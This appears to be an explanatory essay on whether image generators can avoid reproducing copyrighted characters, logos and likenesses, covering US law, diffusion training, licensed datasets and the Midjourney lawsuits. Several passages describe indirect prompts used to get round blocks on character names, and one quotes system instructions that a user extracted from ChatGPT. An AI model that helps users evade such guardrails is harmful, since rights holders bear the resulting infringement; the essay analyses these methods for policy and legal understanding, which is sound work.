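# Can image generators reliably respect copyright and the other unwritten rules of human artists?

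## What a request for a picture leaves unsaid

An image generator is a computer system that turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. A prompt can be as short as "cartoon spaceship", an example from the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025). Many people who type prompts want a new picture for a poster, a game or a shop window, which they would once have wanted from an illustrator. Most of them would assume that an illustrator knows not to use other people's characters without being told. But image generators often produce a famous character, a company's logo or a celebrity's face that nobody named. Rights holders, developers and researchers disagree about whether anyone can fix this and who should be responsible for fixing it.

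*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that the prompt "videogame, plumber" consistently produced pictures of Nintendo's character Mario. Such a picture meets the literal request, since Mario is a plumber from a video game. But the prompt specified only an occupation and a medium, so any number of invented characters would also have fitted it. The person who typed it probably expected one of those, and would be unpleasantly surprised if printing the picture on a T-shirt led to a legal complaint from Nintendo. The unstated rule was roughly "don't give me a character that belongs to someone else unless I ask for it".

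Another person may type the same two terms because they do want Mario and know that the system blocks his name, as OpenAI's generator DALL·E 3 did when He and colleagues tried it. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, a study from Sony AI, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) call the generation inadvertent when the user wasn't seeking the protected character and adversarial when they were. A direct prompt names the protected character, person or brand, while an indirect prompt leaves the name out, even if it describes the character closely. Both kinds of user write indirect prompts, and the words alone often don't show which kind is typing, though an illustrator who was unsure could ask.

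Every prompt leaves some details unspecified, and most of these gaps are harmless. The US Copyright Office asked a generator for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* lists features of the picture that the prompt had not mentioned: the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression, clothes under the robe and, incongruously, a human hand. Few clients would object that the generator chose the breed. The Office has likened the user of such a system to "a client who hires an artist" and gives only general directions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law*, a briefing for the US Congress. The Office made the comparison to argue that the user is not the picture's author, but it also applies to what the user may expect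 of the picture, because a client who leaves the details to an artist has not agreed to every possible way of filling them in.

A stated norm is a rule that someone has put into words, in a law, a contract, a policy or the request itself. An unstated norm is a rule that the person asking expects the artist or the generator to follow without mentioning it. One rule can be both. Copyright statutes are public, yet for the person who wanted a plumber the rule against copying was an unstated norm, because the request did not contain it. Developers can also put into words what their users leave out. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) quotes instructions that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT apparently received for writing prompts to DALL·E, among them "Do not name or directly / indirectly mention or describe copyrighted characters". (The wording comes from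 ChatGPT's answer to a user who was trying to extract it, hence "apparently".)

### Copyright, custom and the client's wishes

People who argue about image generators often conflate what copyright forbids, what artists disapprove of even though it is legal, and what the client wants.

Copyright law and artists' own norms differ on imitation of style. An illustrator who makes a living by mimicking a colleague's style may earn the contempt of other illustrators without infringing copyright. The instructions that ChatGPT reported went further than copyright law here too, ruling out pictures in the style of artists whose latest work dates from after 1912, such as Picasso and Kahlo. That rule makes more sense as commercial caution, or as a concession to how artists feel, than as an account of copyright law.

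Clients differ in how closely they want a picture to resemble a protected character. A parent making a birthday card may want Mario himself. A games studio wants a plumber whom nobody could mistake for Mario, and it might turn down a lawful drawing because it looks too much like a rival's mascot. He et al. measure copyright and the user's wishes separately. One score counts the protected characters that appear, and the other estimates whether the picture still shows the general kind of thing the user wanted, such as a cartoon mouse in place of Mickey. A system that refused every request would get a perfect score on the first measure but be useless to its customers.

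### The law in outline

Most of the lawsuits discussed here are American, so the basic concepts come from US law. Copyright protects the particular way a work expresses something and leaves the underlying ideas free for anyone to use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, gives examples such as wavy lines to show shaking, human expressions on animals' faces, and four legs on a cat. A plumber who has adventures in a video game is also a free idea. An artist's general style is mostly free too, as the Congressional Research Service explains, because copyright protects against the copying of specific works.

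US courts sometimes protect a character in its own right, apart from any single drawing or film. In *DC Comics v. Towle*, a dispute over replicas of the Batmobile, a federal appeals court asked whether the character has physical as well as conceptual qualities, is recognisable as the same character wherever it appears, and is especially distinctive. Mario would easily pass that test. A generated picture can therefore infringe even if it matches no existing picture, and a new pose or background doesn't necessarily prevent that.

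To prove infringement, an owner must show a valid copyright and the copying of original elements of the work. Copying has two parts. First, the defendant must actually have copied the work, so an artist who had never come across Mario and drew him by coincidence would not infringe. An owner can support a claim of copying with evidence that the defendant had access to the work. For an image generator, the Congressional Research Service suggests, the work's presence in the training data might serve as that evidence. Second, the new work must be substantially similar, meaning that it takes enough of the protected expression. Courts have phrased this test in several ways, including whether two works share a "total concept and feel", and counting matching features does not settle it.

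Direct infringement in the United States does not require intent, so a person who copies by accident can still be liable, although innocence may lower the damages. He and colleagues therefore warn users that they may face a claim even when generic keywords produce a character unintentionally. In the plumber example, never having thought of Mario is no defence. Some copying does escape liability as fair use, and parody is a familiar example. Courts judge this US defence on four factors, including the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original.

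Two areas of law related to copyright come up repeatedly. Trade mark law protects signs, such as logos, that identify the business behind a product. Rights in a person's likeness, which Americans usually call the right of publicity, let people object to certain uses of their face, name or voice.

### How a generator turns words into a picture

The trained network inside an image generator is called the model. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), a picture agency sued the company behind the model Stable Diffusion. The judgment, from the English High Court of Justice, plainly explains how such a network learns.

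Developers start with an enormous collection of captioned pictures, which for Stable Diffusion came from the internet. The network starts as a large set of random numbers called weights. A program takes a picture from the collection, compresses it into a smaller numerical form and adds a random amount of noise, like the speckle on an untuned television. The network then estimates the noise, using the caption as a clue. The program compares the estimate with the actual noise and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It works through the collection in small batches and may go through all of it more than once.

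A single picture moves the network's weights only slightly, and other pictures in the same batch may push them the opposite way. When many pictures push the weights in the same direction, the changes add up. So the network comes to associate the word "plumber" with overalls and a wrench, and also with one famous plumber if he appears often enough in the pictures.

To make a picture, the system starts from random noise. Guided by the prompt, the network estimates the noise in the current image, and the system removes some of it. The system repeats this step until a picture that fits the prompt remains. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so the same prompt can produce Mario in different poses.

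The system does not look anything up in the training pictures at this stage, and the model does not store them as files. The model is too small to hold them all. One dataset behind the early versions of Stable Diffusion took up around 220 terabytes, while the weights take up 3.44 gigabytes, about one part in 64,000. The technical experts in the Getty case agreed that the model can still produce near-identical copies of some training pictures. The presumed main cause is that the same picture occurs many times in the training data. Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce a training picture, or a motif that recurs across many of them, such as a popular character. The model can learn Mario's cap, moustache and overalls without retaining any one drawing of him.

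Ownership doesn't affect the basic training procedure. The training error measures how well the network estimates noise, so a picture of Mario counts the same as a photograph that has been out of copyright for decades. For a generator to follow a norm about other people's work, its developer has to do something more, such as select the training pictures, train the model further, or add checks around it.

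Many recent systems offer one such route because they put a language model, the kind of network that powers a chatbot, in front of the image model. He and colleagues describe how a language model in DALL·E 3 first rewrites the user's prompt to add detail and keep to OpenAI's policies. In other systems, a single network handles language and produces the picture. An image model on its own has only a description to match, but developers can give a language model written instructions, such as to invent a new character whenever the user has not named one. Prompt rewriting is one form of guardrail, a check or change that the system applies when someone requests a picture. Other guardrails include blocking certain words and filtering the finished image.

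### What "reliably" could mean

In the strictest sense, a reliable generator never returns a protected character, logo or likeness that the user had no right to. A single violation is enough to fail that standard, and current systems fall far short of it. Hoag and colleagues tested fourteen widely used generators in March 2026, and all of them readily produced recognisable protected material. They note that a match by their automatic detector is not a legal finding. A recognisable Mario may be lawful, as in a parody, and a picture the detector does not flag may still infringe. Because substantial similarity has no sharp boundary, nobody could certify that a generator never infringes, even if it behaved perfectly.

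A business would normally ask for something weaker, that such pictures be rare enough to tolerate. How rare that is depends on how many pictures it makes. Suppose one picture in 10,000 contains a protected character nobody asked for. A designer who makes 200 pictures a year would get one about once in fifty years, while a service that makes ten million pictures a day would produce a thousand a day. The designer could reasonably call the generator reliable, but the service's lawyers could not. The use of the picture also matters, because a stray character does far less harm in a private sketch than on a cereal box.

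The remaining standard is that a generator should do no worse than a competent human illustrator given the same brief. This is demanding in some trades and possibly lax in others, since human artists also copy, sometimes without noticing. Applying it requires knowing how often they copy. A generator could meet this standard and still cause more infringement in total than all the illustrators it competes with, because it produces so many more pictures.

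For any of the three standards, a count of bad pictures should be read alongside the refusal rate, the share of prompts for which the generator declines to return a picture. The recognisable-IP rate, for example, is the share of prompts that yield a picture in which a detector recognises a protected character, person or logo. A developer can push that rate towards zero by letting the generator refuse more often, but a person who wanted a plumber then gets no picture.

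Most people who have thought about the problem take one of three views. Some think a generator can respect copyright only if its developer trains the model on licensed or public-domain pictures from the start. Others see the generator as a tool and think the person who writes the prompt and uses the picture must respect the rules, as they would have to with a pencil or a photocopier. A third group thinks developers can leave the model largely as it is and get good enough behaviour by putting safeguards around it.

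## The view that only licensed training can make a generator respect copyright

People who want licensed training argue that if the developer had permission for every picture used to train a generator, the generator would have nothing to copy that it shouldn't. Gary Marcus and Reid Southen made the best-known case for this in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, published in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in January 2024. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, and Southen is a concept artist who has worked on films such as *The Hunger Games*.

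### The tests on Midjourney and DALL·E 3

Southen ran the first tests in December 2023 on an early version of Midjourney v6, a subscription image generator. He typed short prompts that named films and got back near-copies of shots from them. The next day, Marcus published one in his newsletter that closely resembled a famous still from *Joker*.

Marcus and Southen next left the names of films and characters out of their prompts, since someone who names a film has arguably asked for its pictures. Midjourney still drew Darth Vader, Luke Skywalker and the Mandalorian. The one-word prompt "screencap" (a still captured from a video) produced pictures that closely resembled frames from particular films. In two weeks they found hundreds of examples of recognisable characters. They then tried DALL·E 3 through Microsoft's Bing, where the prompt "animated toys" produced a crowd of what looked like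 trademarked characters.

Midjourney revoked Southen's access and deleted his history on the day he first reported his results. When he opened new accounts to finish the work, the company banned those too and kept his subscription fees. Shortly before Christmas, it apparently added a line to its terms of service forbidding users to try to violate anyone's intellectual property rights. Marcus took the first ban as a sign of guilt. A company might also ban someone for deliberately producing infringing pictures, but either way, outsiders could test Midjourney only as long as the company allowed it.

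Marcus and Southen call examples of this kind existence proofs. A single Darth Vader that nobody asked for shows that a generator can return protected characters unprompted, which settles the question for anyone who defines reliability as never doing so. But the pair were looking for prompts that worked and did not report how many attempts failed, so a designer can't tell from their article whether to expect a stray character in one picture out of ten or one out of ten thousand. Some of the prompts are also weaker evidence than others, because "screencap" more or less asks for a frame from a film or programme, whereas "animated toys" could describe any toys.

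A journalist got similar results from six generators for Tom's Hardware's *Mickey Mouse and Darth Vader smoking pot*. He tried "video game plumber", "video game hedgehog" and "outer space bounty hunter", and each generator produced a protected character for at least one of the three. "Animated toys" gave him Woody and Buzz from *Toy Story* on Midjourney, but Meta's generator returned toys he could not trace to anyone. ChatGPT refused to draw Mickey Mouse by name but then drew Mario when he asked for a video game plumber.

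### The user who cannot know

A user who gets Mario by accident can ask for another picture, because everyone knows what he looks like, but users may not recognise other copied images. Marcus and Southen give an example from a user of the social network X. Suppose somebody asks for a beautiful, very sharp photograph of an otter leaping out of the water. The generator might return a picture nearly identical to one that a wildlife photographer spent three weeks in the rain to take. Hardly anyone would recognise it, and the user would publish it in good faith.

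They argue that a generator can't list the training pictures an output draws on, because training spreads what the model learns from each picture across a huge number of weights. The user therefore gets no credit line or warning. An image search at least returns a link that the user can follow to find a picture's owner, while a generator presents its output as new. A drawing program doesn't cause this problem either, since it contains only the pictures the user imports. A generator's user has to rely on recognising the original, which works for Mario but not for the otter. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Tom's Hardware that a user who doesn't recognise the original could still be liable for damages.

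Filters, like users, mostly catch copies of famous work. A developer can block the name Batman or check finished pictures for Mickey's ears because it knows that those characters exist and that their owners can afford to sue. Nobody at the company has heard of the otter photographer, who probably couldn't afford to. If filters protect only famous work, the remaining way to protect everyone else is to leave their pictures out of the training data until they agree to be included. Marcus and Southen add that a developer can't easily remove a picture afterwards, since it would have to retrain the model after each complaint.

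The otter example is the weak point in this argument, and it seems to be an illustration rather than a documented case of copying. A reader commented under the article that models memorise pictures that occur many times in their training data, and that a wildlife photograph which occurs once would leave too faint a trace to reproduce. This fits what the experts in the Getty case agreed about repeated pictures, and studies that extract memorised pictures from models also support it. If the reader is right, the people whom filters fail to protect are mostly those whose work a model is unlikely to copy closely.

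But a picture can be common on the internet even though its maker is obscure. A stock photograph may appear on hundreds of websites without a credit, and a model could memorise it without any user knowing whose it was. Marcus and Southen report a case closer to this. Someone asked for a man smoking a cigarette in the style of the 1960s and used the result in a video, without realising that it was a near-duplicate of a Getty photograph of Paul McCartney. So the argument holds for fewer people than its proponents suggest, those whose pictures are widely copied but rarely recognised.

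### Permission as a matter of principle

Many supporters of licensing would want it even if generators never copied anything. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who left the company behind Stable Diffusion over its use of other people's work, now runs Fairly Trained, a non-profit that Publishers Weekly describes as promoting ethical training practices. In a TED talk, he says AI companies need people, computing power and data. They may pay a million dollars for an engineer and a billion for a model, he says, yet they expect to get the data for nothing. A creators' campaign says that "Tech giants should not profit from stolen content." *Copyright Licensing For AI Training Won't Make Anything "Fair"*, an article on the technology policy site Techdirt, quotes that line and disagrees, arguing that training analyses pictures and takes nothing from anyone.

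Kaufman (2025), in *Responsible AI Starts with Licensing*, argues on legal grounds that training generally requires the author's express consent because it reproduces protected works, the copies remain stored in a retrievable form, and the output competes with those works in the market. The storage claim holds for pictures a model has memorised, but it is hard to extend to the whole training collection, which is tens of thousands of times larger than the file of weights. The competition claim doesn't depend on memorisation, because an illustrator can lose a commission to a generated picture that resembles nothing she has drawn.

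Marcus and Southen take two positions on licensed training that aren't fully consistent. They conclude that it is the only ethical option "unless and until" someone finds a way to report sources accurately or filter out the vast majority of violations. But elsewhere in the article they write that nobody should use a creator's work for commercial training without consent, and by that standard even a perfect filter would not make unlicensed training acceptable. A licence settles the objection about consent, whatever the generator goes on to draw. Someone would still have to test whether a model trained with permission produces fewer unrequested images of characters such as Mario.

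### A model trained on licensed photographs

CommonCanvas is an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which let other people reuse a work on certain conditions. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) treat it as close to an ideal case of a model that has never trained on an unlicensed picture of Mickey Mouse. When they prompted it with "Mickey Mouse", it still drew a recognisable Mickey. They trace this to personal photographs in the training data, taken in places such as Disney World.

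In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) extended the demonstration to four more characters. Using CommonCanvas-XL-C, they produced recognisable pictures of Spider-Man, Darth Vader, Iron Man and SpongeBob SquarePants, as well as Mickey. SpongeBob had his yellow skin, two front teeth, white shirt and tie. They show two pictures of each character. The random starting point and the setting for how strongly the prompt steers the picture vary across the examples, and the researchers may well have chosen the combinations that worked best. Like the Midjourney tests, the examples show that the model can produce these characters, but not how often it does.

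Alkhatib and colleagues say that the training data contains no copyrighted imagery of the Marvel, Disney and Lucasfilm characters. Yet they print a training photograph for each character beside the generated pictures, with labels identifying the photographs as Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man examples from the dataset. Censor bars on the Iron Man and SpongeBob photographs suggest that they show real people, perhaps in costume. The researchers think the model probably picked up SpongeBob's features from licensed photographs that showed some of them.

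So the model had seen the characters, but the licences didn't cover them. A woman who photographs her friend in a Spider-Man costume owns the copyright in her photograph and may let anyone reuse it, but she can't license Spider-Man. A developer who checks only the photographer's licence will collect thousands of pictures like hers, and the model will learn the costume from them. Relying on these licences might not even give the developer a legal defence. Cooper and colleagues point out that the training process still had access to Mickey through the photographs, which could help his owner prove copying.

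This refutes the simple form of the view, that a generator trained only on licensed pictures can't draw a protected character. It does not show that a model would still draw Spider-Man if the developer had also removed every picture of him, or kept only those Marvel had permitted. It also has no bearing on consent, because the photographers had agreed to let others reuse their pictures.

All the prompts in Alkhatib and colleagues' examples also name the character, and people who type "Spider Man" presumably want Spider-Man. But the person who asked for a plumber didn't want Mario. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis by one of the makers of CommonCanvas, describes tests more relevant to that person, using prompts that only hinted at a character. CommonCanvas was less likely than Stable Diffusion 2 to respond with an iconic character, as one would expect if the licensed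 photographs contained fewer and poorer views of each character. Licensing therefore seems to have reduced the problem for people who never wanted the character.

CommonCanvas was also trained only partly on licensed data. The thesis notes that its text encoder, which turns the words of the prompt into numbers, was trained on captions from LAION, a collection of pictures and captions gathered from the web. The encoder might therefore supply some of the link between a name and a costume, even though the part that draws the image was trained only on licensed photographs.

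A stricter developer could try to close both gaps. *Opt-In Art* (2024) describes an attempt to train a model without any art, using only photographs. Its makers chose a text encoder trained only on language, because one also trained on pictures might already encode visual ideas about art. The photographs themselves were another source of art. Out of 10,000 pictures in the source collection, 315 contained artwork such as tapestries, logos or sculptures. After filtering by caption and by visual similarity to art, 72 in 10,000 still did. At that rate, a training set of a million photographs would include about 7,200 with artwork whose makers had not agreed to its use. The model's makers estimate that about a third of the pictures in a collection used to train an early Stable Diffusion contain artwork. Whether the remaining artwork matters depends on how often the same work recurs. The model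 will probably learn none of the works well if they are thousands of different tapestries, but it might learn a logo that appears in several hundred street scenes.

### What buyers of licensed generators are told

The best-known commercial generator of this kind is Adobe's Firefly. gen-ai.news' *Disney bets on Adobe's Firefly to create brand-safe AI models* (2026) describes Firefly's training data as licensed and public-domain content. Tom's Hardware wrote in early 2024 that all the data was licensed, and that this was why Adobe could promise to indemnify corporate customers if a copyright owner sued them over a picture.

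Adobe's indemnity is useful to a business but is little evidence of what Firefly was trained on. OpenAI also offered its users an indemnity, with some restrictions, and Marcus and Southen think it all but certain that OpenAI trained on copyrighted pictures. Broad descriptions like "licensed content" also leave open the question that CommonCanvas raised. A photographer may have properly licensed a picture of a child's bedroom with a Buzz Lightyear on the shelf. To judge Firefly, a buyer would need to know whether Adobe removes such pictures, and how often Firefly draws Buzz when someone asks for a toy.

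Requiring licences from everyone faces a practical objection. When Forbes asked Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, whether the company had sought consent from artists, he said it had not, because there was no way to gather a hundred million pictures and know where they came from. But CommonCanvas shows that developers can at least assemble a training set in which every photograph has a known licence. Marcus and Southen accept that results might be worse without unlicensed material.

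### Paying to draw Mickey

A developer can also buy the right to draw a character. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies must either filter prompts and pictures aggressively so that Darth Vader doesn't appear by accident, or get permission to show him, which Sag thought was better for both sides.

Disney and OpenAI announced an agreement in December 2025. According to the press release quoted in Gizmodo (2026), OpenAI would get three years of access to more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and *Star Wars*. The characters would appear in videos made with OpenAI's generator Sora and in still images made with ChatGPT, and Disney expected both to start in early 2026. Disney would also take a billion-dollar stake in OpenAI.

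OpenAI would still have needed filters under the licence. According to *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI*, the licence excluded the characters' voices and the likenesses of real actors, as well as sex, drugs, alcohol and scenes with other companies' characters. A generator that may draw Mickey, but not with alcohol or alongside Bugs Bunny, has to check each request or each picture. The licence would also have done little for a games studio that asked for an original cartoon mouse and got Mickey, because OpenAI's right to draw him would not let the studio put him on its packaging.

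The agreement has since collapsed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that OpenAI said on 24 March 2026 that it would discontinue Sora and that it and Disney were winding down their partnership. The permission for still pictures in ChatGPT appears to have ended too. ScreenHub's *Disney exits major deal with OpenAI following sudden closure of Sora* adds that Disney dropped its investment but meant to keep working with AI platforms. Sora became unavailable on 26 April, according to a notice on OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). By August Disney had turned to fan-made TikTok videos for its streaming service, according to Lang's *Disney And TikTok Partner On Fan-Made Shorts For Disney+* (2026). In October The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI wanted to bring the product back, but a revival would not in itself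 renew Disney's permission.

In a newer arrangement, which Adobe (2026) announced in November 2026, Disney's theme-park designers are trying out models customised with Disney's own characters, settings and visual styles. One of them turns a rough sketch into finished concept art. Disney doesn't need to block these models from drawing Mickey, because the people using them work for Disney. Manfredi (2026), in *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*, reports that the companies describe the models as "human-centered and artist-led". The animation press was less enthusiastic, and Lang (2026), in *Disney, Adobe Partner On AI Tools To Automate Concept Art*, contrasted the spending with continuing layoffs. Disney can license Mickey without asking the people who draw him, so a generator can have every permission the law requires and still offend the artists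 whom many supporters of licensing want to protect.

Critics also doubt that a duty to license would help individual artists much. Techdirt's *AI And Copyright* (2025) argues that it would restrict the market to companies that own large collections or can afford access to them, raising prices and reducing the variety of what the tools can express. The Disney agreement is consistent with that concern. Bloomberg reported that the deal was entirely in stock warrants, with no cash licensing fee, and few start-ups have shares that Disney would accept instead of cash. Techdirt's other article argues that because nobody can tell which works contributed to a given picture, a licensing scheme would have to divide the money across the whole training set, making each share extremely small. Under such a scheme, the otter photographer could refuse permission, which he can't do now, but he would probably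 earn little by granting it.

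## The view that the user, not the generator, must respect the rules

People who see an image generator as a tool think the user is the one who must respect other people's work, because the user decides what to ask for, looks at the result and chooses what to do with it. Nobody expects pencil makers to get Disney's permission when people draw Mickey Mouse, but Disney can complain to someone who sells such a drawing. On this view, the same should apply when the drawing comes from a prompt.

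Midjourney (2025) argued for this view at length in August 2025, in its formal answer to a lawsuit by Disney and Universal. It had a strong motive, since the studios were asking for up to $150,000 per infringed work. But some lawyers commenting on the case agree with parts of the argument.

### Why the use can matter more than the picture

Midjourney describes its service as "an instrument for user expression". The service makes pictures only when users tell it to, and Midjourney says users often make many attempts before they get what they want. The company also says it cannot know whether a picture infringes copyright unless the copyright owner complains and it learns how the user is using the picture.

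That last point is the best part of the case. Suppose four people ask for Yoda drinking coffee. One sticks the picture on her fridge. Another, a film designer, uses it to try out an idea and then deletes it. The third publishes it as a cartoon mocking Disney's prices, and the fourth prints it on mugs and sells them. The mug seller is probably infringing, while the cartoonist has a decent claim to fair use. But all four could have started with the same file, so a filter that looked only at the prompt and the picture would have to treat them alike. Midjourney lists legitimate reasons to draw a famous character, including non-commercial fan art and social criticism, and accuses the studios of trying to stifle them all.

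Randall McCarthy, an intellectual property lawyer, said in Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025), "It's never been the law that you're guilty of infringement before you're done painting." He meant that users may change a generated picture before they do anything with it. His claim slightly overstates the law, because US copyright covers making a copy as well as selling one, and an unfinished copy can infringe. But fair use depends partly on purpose, so the user's plans still matter.

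An image generator is more like a video recorder than a pencil. A person needs skill to draw Yoda with a pencil, but the owner of a video recorder could copy a whole film by pressing a button. In 1984 the US Supreme Court still cleared Sony of liability for its recorder, because the recorder also had commercially significant uses that did not infringe copyright. Midjourney cites this case, and if the comparison holds, the company can admit that its system does nearly all the work of making an image and still argue that the user is responsible.

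In its *Terms of Service*, Midjourney now threatens users who infringe intellectual property with legal action or a permanent ban. According to Open Terms Archive's *Midjourney strengthens policies on intellectual property infringements*, the company previously mentioned legal action only where an infringement cost it money. The Decoder's *Midjourney will find you and collect that money* (2023) quotes the earlier wording, which warned "we're going to come find You" to anyone who knowingly infringed and cost the company money.

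For pictures that do infringe, Midjourney wants owners to use its takedown procedure. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law, online services can avoid liability for what their users post if they remove infringing material when an owner reports it. Disney would send the web addresses of particular pictures, and the users who made them could reply. This has the advantage of involving the user, who alone knows what the picture is for. But Disney can report only the pictures it finds, and it won't find one that a user has downloaded and printed on a mug.

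### Whether a model learns as an art student does

Midjourney also defends training its models on billions of publicly available pictures paired with text. It says this resembles how people learn to draw, by absorbing patterns and techniques through exposure and practice without memorising individual works. It also says the model makes each picture from scratch. Much of this matches the technical evidence in the Getty case, except that models do memorise some pictures.

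Even if the comparison with art students were perfect, it would defend how image generators are trained better than it defends the pictures they produce. Few people would mind if a student learned anatomy by copying Spider-Man comics for years, but she would still need Marvel's permission to draw him on a cereal box. Midjourney cites two June 2025 decisions in which US judges called AI training highly transformative, a finding that favours fair use. Those cases were about text, and Bloomberg Government suggests that the judges' reasoning may be less useful to a company whose outputs resemble the works it trained on.

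The comparison is also hard to combine with the one about tools, because a pencil has not learned what Spider-Man looks like. If a model has learned this as an illustrator would, a client might reasonably expect it to have learned the other things an illustrator knows, including that someone owns Spider-Man. Midjourney could reply that its model learned only his appearance, which is plausible given how developers train these models. But the people who run Midjourney know who owns Spider-Man, and they can build that knowledge into the service.

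### What the studios say Midjourney does itself

Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) compares Midjourney to a vending machine. The studios say that Midjourney is the infringer, whatever its customers do next, because it makes the copies on its own system and sells access to them. Robert Rosenberg, an entertainment lawyer, said in Bloomberg Government, "YouTube didn't create the work. Midjourney created the work." Midjourney has confirmed that it took in more than $200 million in 2023 and had nearly 21 million subscribers by September 2024, but it denies that people subscribe to get the studios' characters.

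Midjourney also displays its users' pictures on its Explore page, which people can search without a subscription. The studios searched it for characters such as Yoda, Shrek and Iron Man and printed the results in their complaint. The page also shows the prompts, so a visitor can copy one to get a similar picture. The argument that Midjourney can't know how a picture is being used is weakest here, because Midjourney itself is displaying the picture. Its remaining defence is the takedown law, but the lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg Government disagreed about whether that law protects a company whose own system produces the pictures.

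The studios also say that Midjourney could block their characters. It already blocks nudity and some violence, and they want it to block characters such as Yoda too, either by rejecting prompts or by checking finished pictures. Midjourney admits that it can moderate prompts and that it has taken no measures specific to the studios' works, but it denies that it has to take any.

The ban on nudity undermines the claim that Midjourney can't act without knowing what a picture is for. Midjourney refuses nudes without asking whether they are for, say, an anatomy textbook. It could fairly answer that a company may choose to refuse nudes without having a legal duty to refuse Yoda, and that blocking every Yoda would also block the cartoonist. Yelena Ambartsumian, another lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Government, suspected that Midjourney had a commercial reason to allow recognisable characters, because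 users like them.

Midjourney received letters asking it to stop from Disney in December 2024 and from Universal shortly before the two studios sued. It admits that it did not respond to either letter before the suit, although the studios mention a brief message saying that it was reviewing Disney's. The letters named characters such as Buzz Lightyear and Shrek, but Midjourney says that proper notice has to identify particular pictures. That may be right under the takedown law, but a company that relies on owners to report problems could at least have replied.

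### A user who types "Yoda" and a user who doesn't

One example in the complaint comes from a Reddit user who typed only "yoda" and posted the result. The tool argument works fairly well for this user, who knew who Yoda was and wanted a picture of him. If they go on to sell mugs with the image on them, that is their decision, and Midjourney's terms prohibited infringement.

The user's choice of subject is a good reason to hold the user responsible, but a weaker reason to excuse Midjourney. The user typed only four letters, and the model supplied everything that makes the picture look like Yoda. The studios note that pictures often include costumes and background details that the prompt didn't mention. An illustrator who draws Yoda on commission can also infringe, even though the client chose the subject.

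The other user types "superhero fight scene". Disney and Universal allege that Midjourney returned a picture of Spider-Man for this prompt. Midjourney replied that it did not know whether one of its users had made the picture or used that prompt, and denied the rest of the allegation. That user may have wanted new heroes for their own comic. They chose a genre and an event, and the model added the character. The video recorder that Sony defended in court was different because it taped the programme its user had selected.

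Midjourney's terms don't fit this user well either. The current ban covers people who "try to" violate someone's rights, and the older threat covered those who did so knowingly. The person who wanted a fight scene did neither, but could still be liable if they published the picture.

A defender of the tool view can answer that the user sees the picture before using it. Users can then reject a picture of Spider-Man, but they won't know to reject a copy they don't recognise, like the one of the McCartney photograph. Midjourney's terms also make prompts and pictures public by default, as the company pointed out during the lawsuit, so other people may see a picture before the user has checked it.

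Kelsey Farish, an entertainment lawyer in London, told Bloomberg Government that it was a "weak argument" to give consumers the ability to infringe and then leave them to comply with the law. Many consumers don't know copyright law or how the developer trained the model. She added that not all copying is unlawful, so she objects to leaving compliance to users but isn't asking for a ban on famous characters.

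Many prompts fall between these two. The complaint repeats one of Marcus and Southen's prompts, "yellow 3d cartoon character with goggles and overalls", which produced the Minions from *Despicable Me*. Someone could type that to get round a block on the name, or because they half-remembered the film. Another prompt, just "Pixar", returned the monster Sulley, but the user might have wanted a new character in that studio's style. The more precisely a prompt describes a character, the more reasonable it is to treat the picture as the user's choice.

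### How often it happens, and what the lawsuit may reveal

If the prompt "superhero fight scene" returns Spider-Man once in a thousand attempts, Midjourney could plausibly call it an accident. If it returns him every other time, the user has little control over whether he appears. The lawsuit could produce evidence of how often this happens, because Midjourney holds its users' prompts and the pictures they received.

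The studios filed their suit in June 2025. Warner Bros. and its comics publisher DC, whose characters include Superman, Bugs Bunny and Scooby-Doo, brought a similar suit that September, about a month after Midjourney answered the first. The federal court in Los Angeles then combined the cases, as Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* records.

The two sides next fought over what each had to disclose. Midjourney asked for every prompt the studios or their agents had tried while preparing their complaints, and the resulting pictures. It argued that the studios could otherwise show only their successes and make infringement look more common than it is. On 15 June 2026 a magistrate judge refused, as the law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2026) explains in *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*. The studios must hand over the prompts behind the pictures in their complaints,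 which they had agreed to do, and any other pictures that appeared alongside them. The work-product doctrine, which protects material that lawyers prepare for litigation, lets them keep the rest secret, because a list of the prompts the lawyers rejected would reveal how they were thinking about the case.

This leaves a gap in the evidence, because the complaint would look the same whether the studios' lawyers got Spider-Man the first time they typed "superhero fight scene" or only after two hundred tries. The other pictures from the same attempt help a little, since if three of them show invented heroes, Spider-Man was not inevitable. But successes alone can't show how often the prompt produces Spider-Man, and Marcus and Southen's tests had the same problem.

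Tushnet thinks the ruling may be misguided because it makes it harder to find out how difficult it was to get an infringing picture. As a possible remedy, she suggests that if a developer shows it tried to prevent such pictures, the copyright owner would then have to prove that the safeguards failed, which might not require the lawyers' private notes. This might not help Midjourney much, because it admitted that it took no measures specific to the studios' works.

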